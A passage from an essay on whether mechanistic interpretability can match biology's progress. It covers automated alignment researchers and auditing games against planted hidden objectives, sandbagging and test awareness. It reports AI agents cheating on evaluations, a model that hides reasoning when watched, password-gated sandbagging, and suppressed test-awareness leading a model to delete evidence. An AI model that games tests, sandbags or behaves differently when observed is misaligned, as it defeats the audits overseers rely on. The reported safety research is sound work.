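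Even so, Kyllmann and Keesey conclude that the connectome has been "necessary but rarely sufficient". In the feeding study, biologists already knew which neurons taste sugar and which one moves the proboscis. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) also relied on knowing what a circuit was for. The researchers knew the connections of 64 cell types but not the properties of the neurons, so they estimated these by training the simulated circuit to detect motion. Its activity then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can measure all of a network's activity but usually don't know what each part is for.

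### Comparing the sizes

Counted by connections or weights, the two language models below fall between a fly and a person, though the smaller one has fewer neurons than the fly:

| System | Neurons | Connections or weights |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | about 7,300 |
| Fruit fly brain | about 140,000 | more than 50 million |
| Human brain | about 86 billion | roughly 100 trillion |
| GPT-2 Small (2019) | about 37,000 | 124 million |
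| GPT-3 (2020) | about 4.7 million | 175 billion |

(The figures for the two OpenAI models count only neurons in the MLP layers. Companies rarely publish the sizes of newer models, and some probably have trillions of weights.)

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a system is to understand. The curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1 has about 50,000 parameters, nearly eight times the number of chemical synapses in the worm, yet researchers understood it well enough to rebuild it by hand. The circuit performs only one task, while the worm's nervous system controls a whole animal. A synapse is also more complicated than a weight, which is a single number. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* adds that biological neurons perform more sophisticated computations than artificial ones. But it also suggests that brains might be easier to study because widespread activity uses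 more energy, which favors keeping each computation in one place, and because brain regions specialize in somewhat consistent ways.

The more important difference is that researchers know how many neurons the worm has, but not how many features a model has. The worm has 302 neurons, and Randi and colleagues recorded 186 of the 188 in its head. Amodei guessed that a model has a billion or more features, while Anthropic had found 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet. Spending a minute on each of a billion features, without a break, would take one person about 1,900 years, so Anthropic has AI systems label them. Amodei also expects a model to contain millions of circuits, but researchers had found only a small number by hand.

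### What stays difficult when everything is visible

In March 2026, Olah gave a talk at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. According to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he argued that language models are easier to study than the brain, so people who can't understand the models probably can't understand the brain either. The attendee, a neuroscientist, agreed. If they are right, interpretability is a good test of whether lack of data was ever the main obstacle to understanding the brain.

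Choosing the right units remains difficult. Olah (2023) explains in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that the weights between two neurons mean little until researchers know what the neurons detect. In one image network, a neuron that detects dog heads connects to one that detects a dog's head and neck. Knowing this, researchers can see that the weights are strongest on the side where the head should be. He compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the form that a computer runs. An engineer can read every instruction in it without knowing which parts of the memory hold which variables.

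A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network keeps track of temperature and humidity, but stores their sum and their difference. A researcher reads two activations, 50 and −10. Both readings are exact, but neither is the temperature or the humidity. To recover them, the researcher has to combine the readings in the right way:

temperature = (50 + (−10)) ÷ 2 = 20
humidity = (50 − (−10)) ÷ 2 = 30

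A real model has thousands of activations in each layer and, because of superposition, more concepts than activations. Olah says defining a feature is "extremely hard", and that until researchers understand superposition, a model could always show unknown behavior without warning. Biologists argue about units too. Kyllmann and Keesey describe "lumpers" and "splitters" who disagree over how finely to divide neurons into types, but both camps agree on what a neuron is.

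A network is also difficult to summarize. Its weights describe it completely, but that description is far too long to serve as an explanation, and any shorter one omits something. Kyllmann and Keesey note that standard summaries of a connectome, such as which neurons are hubs, depend on how many synapses researchers require before counting two neurons as connected. Researchers who draw an attribution graph make similar choices when they discard weak influences and group features together. Averages can mislead too. If a component raises the score of the correct answer by 1 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its average effect is zero, and a researcher might conclude that it does nothing. Randi and colleagues saw similar variation in worms, where the same neuron sometimes excited another and sometimes inhibited it.

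Researchers also have to decide which inputs to examine. Millions of recordings sound like a lot, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments can receive this many different prompts of just 20 entries:

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adjusting a picture until a neuron responds helps with image networks because a pixel's brightness can change gradually. This method is harder to use on text, since words can't be adjusted that way. The choice of input can also determine whether a part seems important. In the simulated fly, silencing a single neuron usually had the greatest effect when the sugar taste was weak. With a strong taste, other neurons seemed able to make up for the loss, so someone who tested only strong tastes would have missed much of what the silenced neurons do.

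### Does knowledge of one model transfer to the next?

Worm researchers study a subject that stays the same, an advantage that Olah does not list. A biologist today can find the neurons that Chalfie studied in the 1980s and build on his results. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and two successors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, within a year. If findings do not transfer between models, researchers have to start again every few months.

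The early evidence, mostly from image networks, was encouraging. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah says he found that separate networks had learned the same detectors, connected by the same weights. Some of these detectors resemble neurons in people. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, he says he had doubted that the link between artificial networks and brains was more than superficial, but changed his mind because he kept finding things that neuroscientists had already discovered. For example, some neurons in CLIP respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Years earlier, neuroscientists had found a neuron in a patient's brain that responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

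Studies of language models from 2026 suggest that general patterns transfer between models better than details do. Ahmad and colleagues found central neurons in all four of their models, but in different layers each time, so a researcher studying a fifth model would know what to look for but not where. Gurnee and colleagues' main results also held in more than one model, but researchers have to recalculate the Jacobian lens for each model because it depends on the weights. The same is true of sparse autoencoders, so researchers can't simply reuse a list of labeled features from one model on another trained from scratch.

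It can even be hard to tell whether a finding has transferred. Goodfire's 2025 essay cites a study in which researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase, and add them by rotation. Lindsey and colleagues describe addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku differently, with one set of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. The two accounts may describe the same mechanism. If one turn of the staircase corresponds to ten, the position around it gives the last digit and the height gives the approximate size. Researchers with access to Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights could find out by looking for the helix there.

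## Can interpretability do in years what took biology a century?

Companies replace their AI models within months, so interpretability researchers have little time if they must find a mechanism again in every new model. Biologists had no deadline. The century in the question runs roughly from 1900, when biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance, to 2003, when the Human Genome Project ended. The full history, from the discovery of cells to gene editing, is longer. The table lists the main steps in each field in order, and entries share a row only because of their place in that order.

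| Year | Biology | Year | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1838–39 | Schleiden and Schwann propose that plants and animals consist of cells | 2015 | Google engineers generate pictures that show what an image network detects |
| 1866 | Mendel publishes his experiments on inheritance in peas | 2020 | *Zoom In* describes features and circuits in image networks |
| 1900 | Biologists rediscover Mendel's work | 2021 | Anthropic finds simple mechanisms in small language models |
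| 1944 | Avery, MacLeod and McCarty identify DNA as the genetic material in bacteria | 2022 | Elhage and colleagues demonstrate superposition in small networks |
| 1953 | Watson and Crick describe the double helix | 2023 | Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features in small language models |
| 1961–66 | Biochemists work out the genetic code | 2024 | Anthropic finds over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet |
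| 2003 | The Human Genome Project ends | 2025 | Lindsey and colleagues trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| 2012 | Researchers aim the bacterial protein Cas9 at chosen DNA, the basis of CRISPR gene editing | 2026 | Gurnee and colleagues read unspoken words with the Jacobian lens |

Biology's list of steps covers more than 170 years and interpretability's covers 11, but the steps aren't equivalent. Nobody now doubts the DNA structure that Watson and Crick described in 1953, whereas interpretability researchers still have no agreed definition of a feature. Interpretability may be closer to biology in the 1840s than in 1953, judged by how settled its basic unit is.

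Medical uses took even longer. After the discovery of the double helix, biochemists had to learn how cells read DNA, and then how to cut out a gene and join it to another organism's DNA, which they first did in 1973. Five years later they had bacteria that made human insulin. The FDA approved this insulin, the first medicine made this way, in 1982, 29 years after the discovery of the double helix. Gene editing reached patients sooner. Britain approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder, in 2023, 11 years after the key experiment. The delay varies even more for diagnostic instruments. Doctors were using X-rays within months of their discovery in 1895, but hospitals got their first MRI scanners about 35 years after physicists demonstrated the underlying effect in 1946.

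### Amodei's dates

A critic could accept the analogy and use these figures to argue against interpretability. If neural networks are like organisms, useful knowledge of them will probably take decades to acquire, and long before then companies will have built the systems that this knowledge was supposed to make safe.

Amodei's April 2025 forecasts raise the same problem. He said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If that AI came in 2027 and the MRI in 2030, there would be three years without a reliable way to examine it. Anthropic's official goal was more ambitious, which was to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

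In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus over the past year from a long-term plan for complete reverse engineering to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning see less of what the model does. Lindsey considers better methods for reading a model's activations an urgent need, which suggests that Anthropic had not yet met the goal of reliably detecting most problems. When Lindsey wrote, in December 2026, at most about a year remained to meet it.

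Meanwhile, AI development seems to have sped up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's cofounders thinks AI could improve itself without human involvement as early as 2027. Both statements come from people who sell AI. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing before a stock-market launch. But Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI's new model Astra recognized about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Developers may therefore need to look inside models sooner than Amodei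 expected.

### What slowed biology down

Defenders of interpretability can reply that biology was slow for reasons that don't apply to software. Mendel spent eight years growing peas. The most famous X-ray photograph of DNA, from Rosalind Franklin's laboratory, needed an exposure of about 60 hours. The Human Genome Project took 13 years, but a modern machine can read a human genome in less than a day. Researchers can often repeat an experiment on a neural network in seconds, and they don't have to wait for a patient to recover to see whether a change worked.

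But equipment does not explain all of biology's delays. Other scientists largely ignored Mendel's paper for 34 years, although repeating his experiments required little more than a garden. In 1944 many biologists doubted that DNA could carry heredity, because they wrongly believed that its four units repeated in a fixed order and that only proteins were varied enough. They had good evidence but no understanding of DNA that could explain it. Faster machines don't remove this kind of obstacle. The builders of the minimal cell faced the same obstacle even though they knew the cell's full genome.

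Biologists could move quickly when conditions were right, as they did in deciphering the genetic code, which matches three-letter "words" to the building blocks of proteins. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei worked out the first word in 1961, and five years later biochemists had all 64. They knew how many words there were, they could test each one in a similar way, and competing laboratories could check the results. Few questions in interpretability meet these conditions, since nobody knows how many features a model contains or what would count as a complete list.

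### Automated researchers

A second reply is that AI systems can do much of the research themselves. The best recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley. The study tested whether AI agents could find training methods that correct ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests, in small open models.

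Each run began with four agents that surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on one problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests. The automated researchers could read one another's results but never saw the test questions. For each test, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

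share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

It then combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method therefore had to help on every test to score above zero. If a method closed half the gap on two of three tests and none of it on the other, its ordinary average would be one-third, but its geometric mean would be zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

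The automated researchers made progress on all ten problems. Their top method for each problem beat the original model on a test that Chen and colleagues had kept hidden from them, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also had 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research, spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. But the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the automated researchers tried about 150 methods per problem. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also bound to overstate somewhat how good that method is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and see the automated researchers as a source of many promising methods for people to refine.

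They also tested whether a weaker AI could correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behavior, close to the 72% scored by the model Anthropic released after full safety training. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise this particular score, so the released model may be better in ways the audit didn't measure. The result still matters for interpretability because people will want help studying models more capable than any system they already trust.

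None of the ten problems was about interpretability. The automated researchers had to change models' behavior, and a method scored well if it worked, whether or not anyone knew why. They came closest to interpretability when working on disguised harmful requests, where some methods edited the "refusal direction", a pattern of activation that helps determine whether a model refuses. The agents used this pattern, but human researchers had discovered it two years earlier. Chen and colleagues also say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research whose quality is hard to judge. One of their examples is getting a model to reveal what it knows but does not say, which is close to what many people want from interpretability.

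### Faster description or faster understanding?

AI systems already label features on a scale that people could not match. This labeling is descriptive, like sorting the parts of a radio by shape and color. The quality of the labels is uncertain because automatic labels scored well even on random networks.

Automation could speed up understanding too, where a program can check the answer. An automated researcher could try to recover a circuit planted in a network, predict how an intervention will affect prompts it has not seen, or find features that beat those from a hundred randomized copies of the network. As with the genetic code, other people can test the answers. An automated researcher could work through thousands of these tasks and report every failure, which human researchers rarely do.

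It is less clear whether automated researchers would come up with the new concepts that interpretability seems to need. On the problem of flattery, 98% of their proposals were versions of one approach that built on a 2023 study. When Chen and colleagues withheld the survey of earlier research, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they ran each condition only once. The automated researchers' methods also grew more complicated as a run went on, but among methods from the same stage, the more complicated ones did no better. The researchers seem to have been trying variations more than improving their understanding of the problem. But when the experimenters accepted only proposals that a language model judged novel, the winning methods scored as more novel than the human ideas and did at least as well on the main tests. Automated researchers may therefore propose conventional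 ideas partly because nobody asks them for novel ones.

Better ideas from people may not be what is missing either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. But the agents in both groups had read the same human research beforehand, so the result is weak evidence about a field where the right idea has not yet been published.

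Automation also speeds up the development of AI itself. Suppose a reliable scanner would take eight years to develop at the old pace and powerful AI would take two. If automation doubles the speed of both, the scanner takes four years and powerful AI takes one. The gap shrinks from six years to three, but the scanner still arrives after powerful AI. Chen and colleagues fear that automation may help safety research less than other AI research, because it is easier to measure whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become safer.

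### Can people trust the results?

Automated researchers could cause harm through honest mistakes as well as deliberate sabotage. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI intends to deceive them. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts can reasonably disagree. The most worrying tasks are fuzzy ones on which people make systematic errors of judgment. Inferring how a model will behave in the world from a reading of its internals could easily be one of them.

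On such tasks, training an AI to satisfy human reviewers removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The remaining mistakes may also be unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being examined. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer might not look for it.

Another danger is that several pieces of evidence share the same flaw. Suppose that three checks each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

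0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. If they all fail on the same models, the chance is still one in ten. Copies of one AI system have the same weights and training, so their mistakes are likely to overlap. The study by Chen and colleagues has this weakness, since Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed suspected cases of cheating.

Those reviews confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would give it a higher score. Human scientists do something similar when they repeat an analysis until it gives the result they want. In interpretability, an agent could try one layer after another until it finds a feature that fits its explanation. None of the cheating affected the methods that Chen and colleagues reported, but they say their agents were not trying hard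 to avoid detection. The rate may also depend on how hard the task is. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible programming tasks 45% of the time.

Scientists normally correct each other's mistakes over time, as physicists did when they gave up the ether, the substance once thought to carry light. Bowkis and colleagues point out that correction may come too late with AI, because a company that wrongly believes a model is safe could release it before anyone finds the error.

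Automated research has one advantage here. Chen and colleagues made their agents describe every method before seeing the result, and a program enforced the rule. This resembles preregistration, which the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku lacked. Automated researchers are easier to trust when they must follow strict rules like this one and a program they cannot alter checks the outcome.

An automated search could also make the interpretability tests it uses less reliable. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the questions that developers keep out of training so that a model cannot learn the answers. If developers train a model to do well on an interpretability test, the model may learn to pass without becoming any safer. Even repeatedly using the test to choose between training methods slowly weakens it. An agent that tries 150 methods and keeps the one with the best result would weaken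 the test very quickly.

### Slowing AI development

The remaining reply is to give researchers more time. In 2025 Amodei doubted that this was possible, and compared it to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought a slowdown might become possible only with truly compelling evidence of danger, which interpretability was most likely to provide. By September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown himself, because of the speed of progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. That incident showed the danger through the agents' actions rather than through interpretability.

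Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little sense in the pause that some people proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone effectively. He compared studying their dangers at that stage to investigating human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He is right that nobody can study strategic deception in a model that isn't capable of it, but the comparison slightly understates what simple systems can teach. Experiments on bacteria taught biologists what genes are made of, and interpretability researchers have learned about superposition from tiny networks. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists interpretability among the areas he wants companies to work on during the extra time.

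His plan has three steps: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, agreements among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) adds proposals for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

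The delays so far have been short. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, Rodriguez reports, but then released Astra even though outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. Rodriguez argues that no company wants to slow down first because its rivals would take its customers and best researchers.

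Governments have not removed that pressure. Alberto writes that President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Even the first step has run into difficulty. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk supported Amodei's call but expects research to continue at the same speed while companies withhold some results from the public. That would give researchers more time before a model's release, but it would not protect anyone from a model that is dangerous inside the company.

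By Amodei's 2025 estimates, two extra years would move powerful AI from 2027 to 2029, still a year before the earliest date he gave for an "MRI for AI". But researchers might get more done in that time if companies released new models less often. They could study the same model for years, as biologists have done with the worm, and spend less effort rediscovering known mechanisms.

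## What has partial understanding found in safety audits?

In a safety audit, auditors look for harmful aims or behavior in a model. They can't easily tell how much they have missed in an ordinary model, because nobody has a list of its problems. Researchers therefore also practice on models with planted problems, much as they test sparse autoencoders on planted features. In these exercises, called auditing games, one team trains the model and another team, which doesn't know the details, tries to find the problem.

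### A hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. Reward models score some answers higher than they should, and a language model that has learned these biases can get high scores without being more helpful.

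The researchers first trained the model on fictional documents about a study that listed such biases, including a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on some of the biases, but it began to act on the others too, and on new ones described to it in conversation. It had apparently learned a general aim and not only a set of habits. They also penalized the model for mentioning the biases, and it kept its motives secret when asked.

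Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The successful teams could examine the model's internals and its training data. They used methods including sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to trick the model into revealing its objective. The fourth team could only chat with the model. The result is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the fourth team also lacked the training data. That data included documents that described the biases outright, so a lucky search could reveal much of the answer.

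Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, which can attempt it many times without remembering the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often stuck with an early idea. Combining the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. In one attempt, an agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

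Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to the agents' success. This is more direct evidence for interpretability than the human teams' results, but the researchers had also used this game to improve the agents, which may have inflated the success rates. The agents made mistakes that people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation, so the tools that helped them most may not be the most helpful to a human team.

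Conversation can also reveal a lot without any of these tools. Another of Anthropic's agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviors in a different set of test models by holding hundreds of conversations with each model. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

### The circuits behind it

Lindsey and colleagues studied the model from the game in their work on the "biology" of language models. They trained a 10-million-feature transcoder on ordinary text and the fictional documents, but not on conversations. One feature responded almost exclusively to passages about the fictional study. The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, formatted as a chat between a person and an assistant, and the feature was active in all of them. Without the chat format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of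 the biases concerned poems. The researchers concluded that the biases had become tied to the assistant character the model plays, whatever the subject of the conversation.

They tested this by suppressing the features for the biases. According to the fictional study, reward models prefer a poem that is followed by a verse about the poem itself. The model added such verses even though the researchers had never directly trained it to do so. When they suppressed the features, the probability of an added verse fell from about 48% to 12%. In another test, after answering a question about law schools, the model told the user to call the emergency number 911 in 42% of 50 attempts and to vote in 56%. With the features suppressed, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

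The account was less complete for chocolate. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", but most of the support for this answer came from paths that did not involve the bias features. The researchers had trained this habit directly, and the model seems to have learned it as a separate reflex. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but an auditor who knew only about those features would have missed the main reason for the original answer.

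Lindsey and colleagues knew the objective before they started, so they were explaining a known problem rather than discovering one. However, their result suggests that an auditor with less prior knowledge could list the features that are active in every chat and look for any that don't belong. Those features might still be hard to recognize. Five other features seemed related to the biases, but the texts that activated them most were harder to interpret, and someone who had never heard of the biases might have overlooked them.

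### Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behavior

Nanda and colleagues' main example of useful partial understanding involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic audited before releasing it in 2025. Nobody had planted a problem in this model. The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to do something wrong, such as destroying evidence. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's testing, states that the model took no harmful action in any of them. In more than 80% of its responses, the model also said that the situation looked like a test.

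Auditors didn't need interpretability to suspect a problem. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. But when a model recognizes a test and behaves well, auditors can't tell from the transcript how it would have behaved if it hadn't recognized the test.

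To find out, Anthropic's researchers chose 14 activation patterns that might represent this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The researchers had found four of these ten by looking for features that were more active on tests for misbehavior than they had been in an earlier version of the model. The other four of the 14 patterns came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation.

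When the researchers suppressed any of the 14 patterns, the model was less likely to mention that it was being tested. For some patterns, it also began to take harmful actions. In one scenario, the model had been sharing a company's secret techniques with students, and it had a chance to delete the evidence before an inspection. It normally refused to delete it, without mentioning a test. With one of the patterns suppressed, it deleted the evidence. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the other autoencoder features, and the model took no harmful actions.

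The roughly 8% that Nanda and colleagues cite comes from the most effective patterns, which led to harmful actions in 8–9% of scenarios. Most of the others had rates of 0–5%. A result of 8 in 100 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and it is probably an overestimate because it is the highest of 14 results. Even the highest rate was below the previous model Claude Sonnet 4's rate of roughly 11% without any intervention.

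The effect also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised the number of harmful actions from zero to one or a few, while Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in more than 40% of the scenarios. On a test about financial crimes, the number stayed at zero. The results support Anthropic's conclusion that the model behaved well partly because it recognized tests, but had also improved in other ways.

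The intervention may have changed more than the model's recognition of tests. The suppressed patterns could also have represented ethical behavior, though Anthropic thought this unlikely because the contrasting prompts mentioned neither good nor bad conduct. In the example with the deleted files, the model acted without writing out any reasoning about the decision, which is unusual when it misbehaves without intervention, so the suppression may simply have made it less thoughtful. Anthropic also checked an earlier version of the model without intervening. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features weakly predicted which were harmful.

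A simpler method found some of the unspoken recognition without identifying any features. The researchers compared the scores that the new and old models gave to each possible next word, and exaggerated the difference:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If a word's score had risen from 1 to 3 and α was 1, the amplified score would be 3 + (3 − 1) = 5. The amplified model called some scenarios tests when the normal model had not. This helped show that the new model might recognize more tests than it mentioned, but the researchers needed the suppression experiments to examine how recognition affected its behavior. Anthropic recommended making tests more realistic, which would reduce the problem without requiring anyone to understand the model's internals.

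### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

The auditors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong hint about what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how well an investigator does when it knows that a model has a planted behavior but not what the behavior is. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and invented citations about AI safety. For each behavior, they made four versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, for a total of 56 models. Half learned the behavior from documents describing it and half from example conversations. They also trained every model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method.

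The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best three tools worked entirely from the outside:

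| Tool added to chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Have the model continue a piece of raw text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Write the first words of the model's answer for it | 51.6% |

If a model has learned to conceal something only when it speaks as an assistant, these tools can reveal it. The tools were effective only when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. When the agent wrote its own, they did no better than chat.

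Tools that used the models' internals were less effective. On the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, while chat alone reached 40.2% and having the model continue raw text reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the internal tools averaged almost 4 percentage points below chat. The worst was a form of steering meant to make the model more honest. It reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

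Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. One model had a planted skepticism about laws regulating AI. On the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. With two of the outside tools, however, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this behavior. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and this led the agent to identify the behavior.

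Some of the failures were the investigator's fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features related to programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have made better use of this evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that some of the difference between tools could disappear as agents improve.

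The study therefore shows that a tool can produce relevant information without making an audit more successful, though not that internal methods are useless. Results also depended heavily on how the behavior was planted. On the hardest quarter of the models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even these results may be optimistic for real audits, because training a model on one narrow behavior can leave unusually clear traces inside it, and a real auditor can't assume that there is exactly one thing to find.

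### Models that hid their abilities

The UK's AI Security Institute organized a game in which auditors looked for sandbagging, which is when a model does worse on a test than it could. A model that hides a dangerous ability this way might reach the public without the necessary safeguards. Some of the models in the game were harmless, so the auditors could also lose by raising false alarms.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret password. Cedar imitated a weaker model on many kinds of task. For example, when asked to count the instruments in a list that included five trombones, it gave the correct answer, 11, with the password and 8 without it. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. Its password was the number of spaces used to indent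 the description of its tools.

The team also gave some models odd behaviors to confuse the auditors. One harmless model sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning, and another used too many double negatives. The third harmless model was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger and seemed to underperform for its size.

The auditors knew that some models might be sandbagging, but not which ones or on which tests. In the first phase, they had 160 working hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes trained to detect deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They found all three harmless models suspicious, and wrote that Cedar was the only one they would be confident in releasing.

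The probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar on many of the tests, and would have led to somewhat better conclusions than the transcripts and prompts did. But they also raised false alarms, especially about double negatives. The team that prepared the models had expected this, because it had seen such probes react to double negatives before. The auditors had no good way to tell which alarms were real, and didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

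In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. They trained a model on one correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors identified it. They also became less suspicious of one harmless model, but they lost confidence in their correct judgment about Oak, so their final result was two out of five. They ran out of time to try the method on the hacking challenges, where it would probably have exposed Oak.

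This training was the most effective method in the game, even though it requires no explanation of how a model hides its ability. It restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend using it to remove possible sandbagging even when no one has detected any. Developers can then measure a model's abilities more accurately.

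After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and probes trained specifically on sandbagging. Both methods looked promising, but the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, and they did not claim that these methods would have won the game. The game also had only one team of auditors, and Taylor and colleagues don't treat its results as an estimate of how often each method works. The sandbagging was artificial, and a model that developed it on its own might write about its strategy, which would make it easier to catch, or it might resist the extra training.

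### Findings in 2026 system cards

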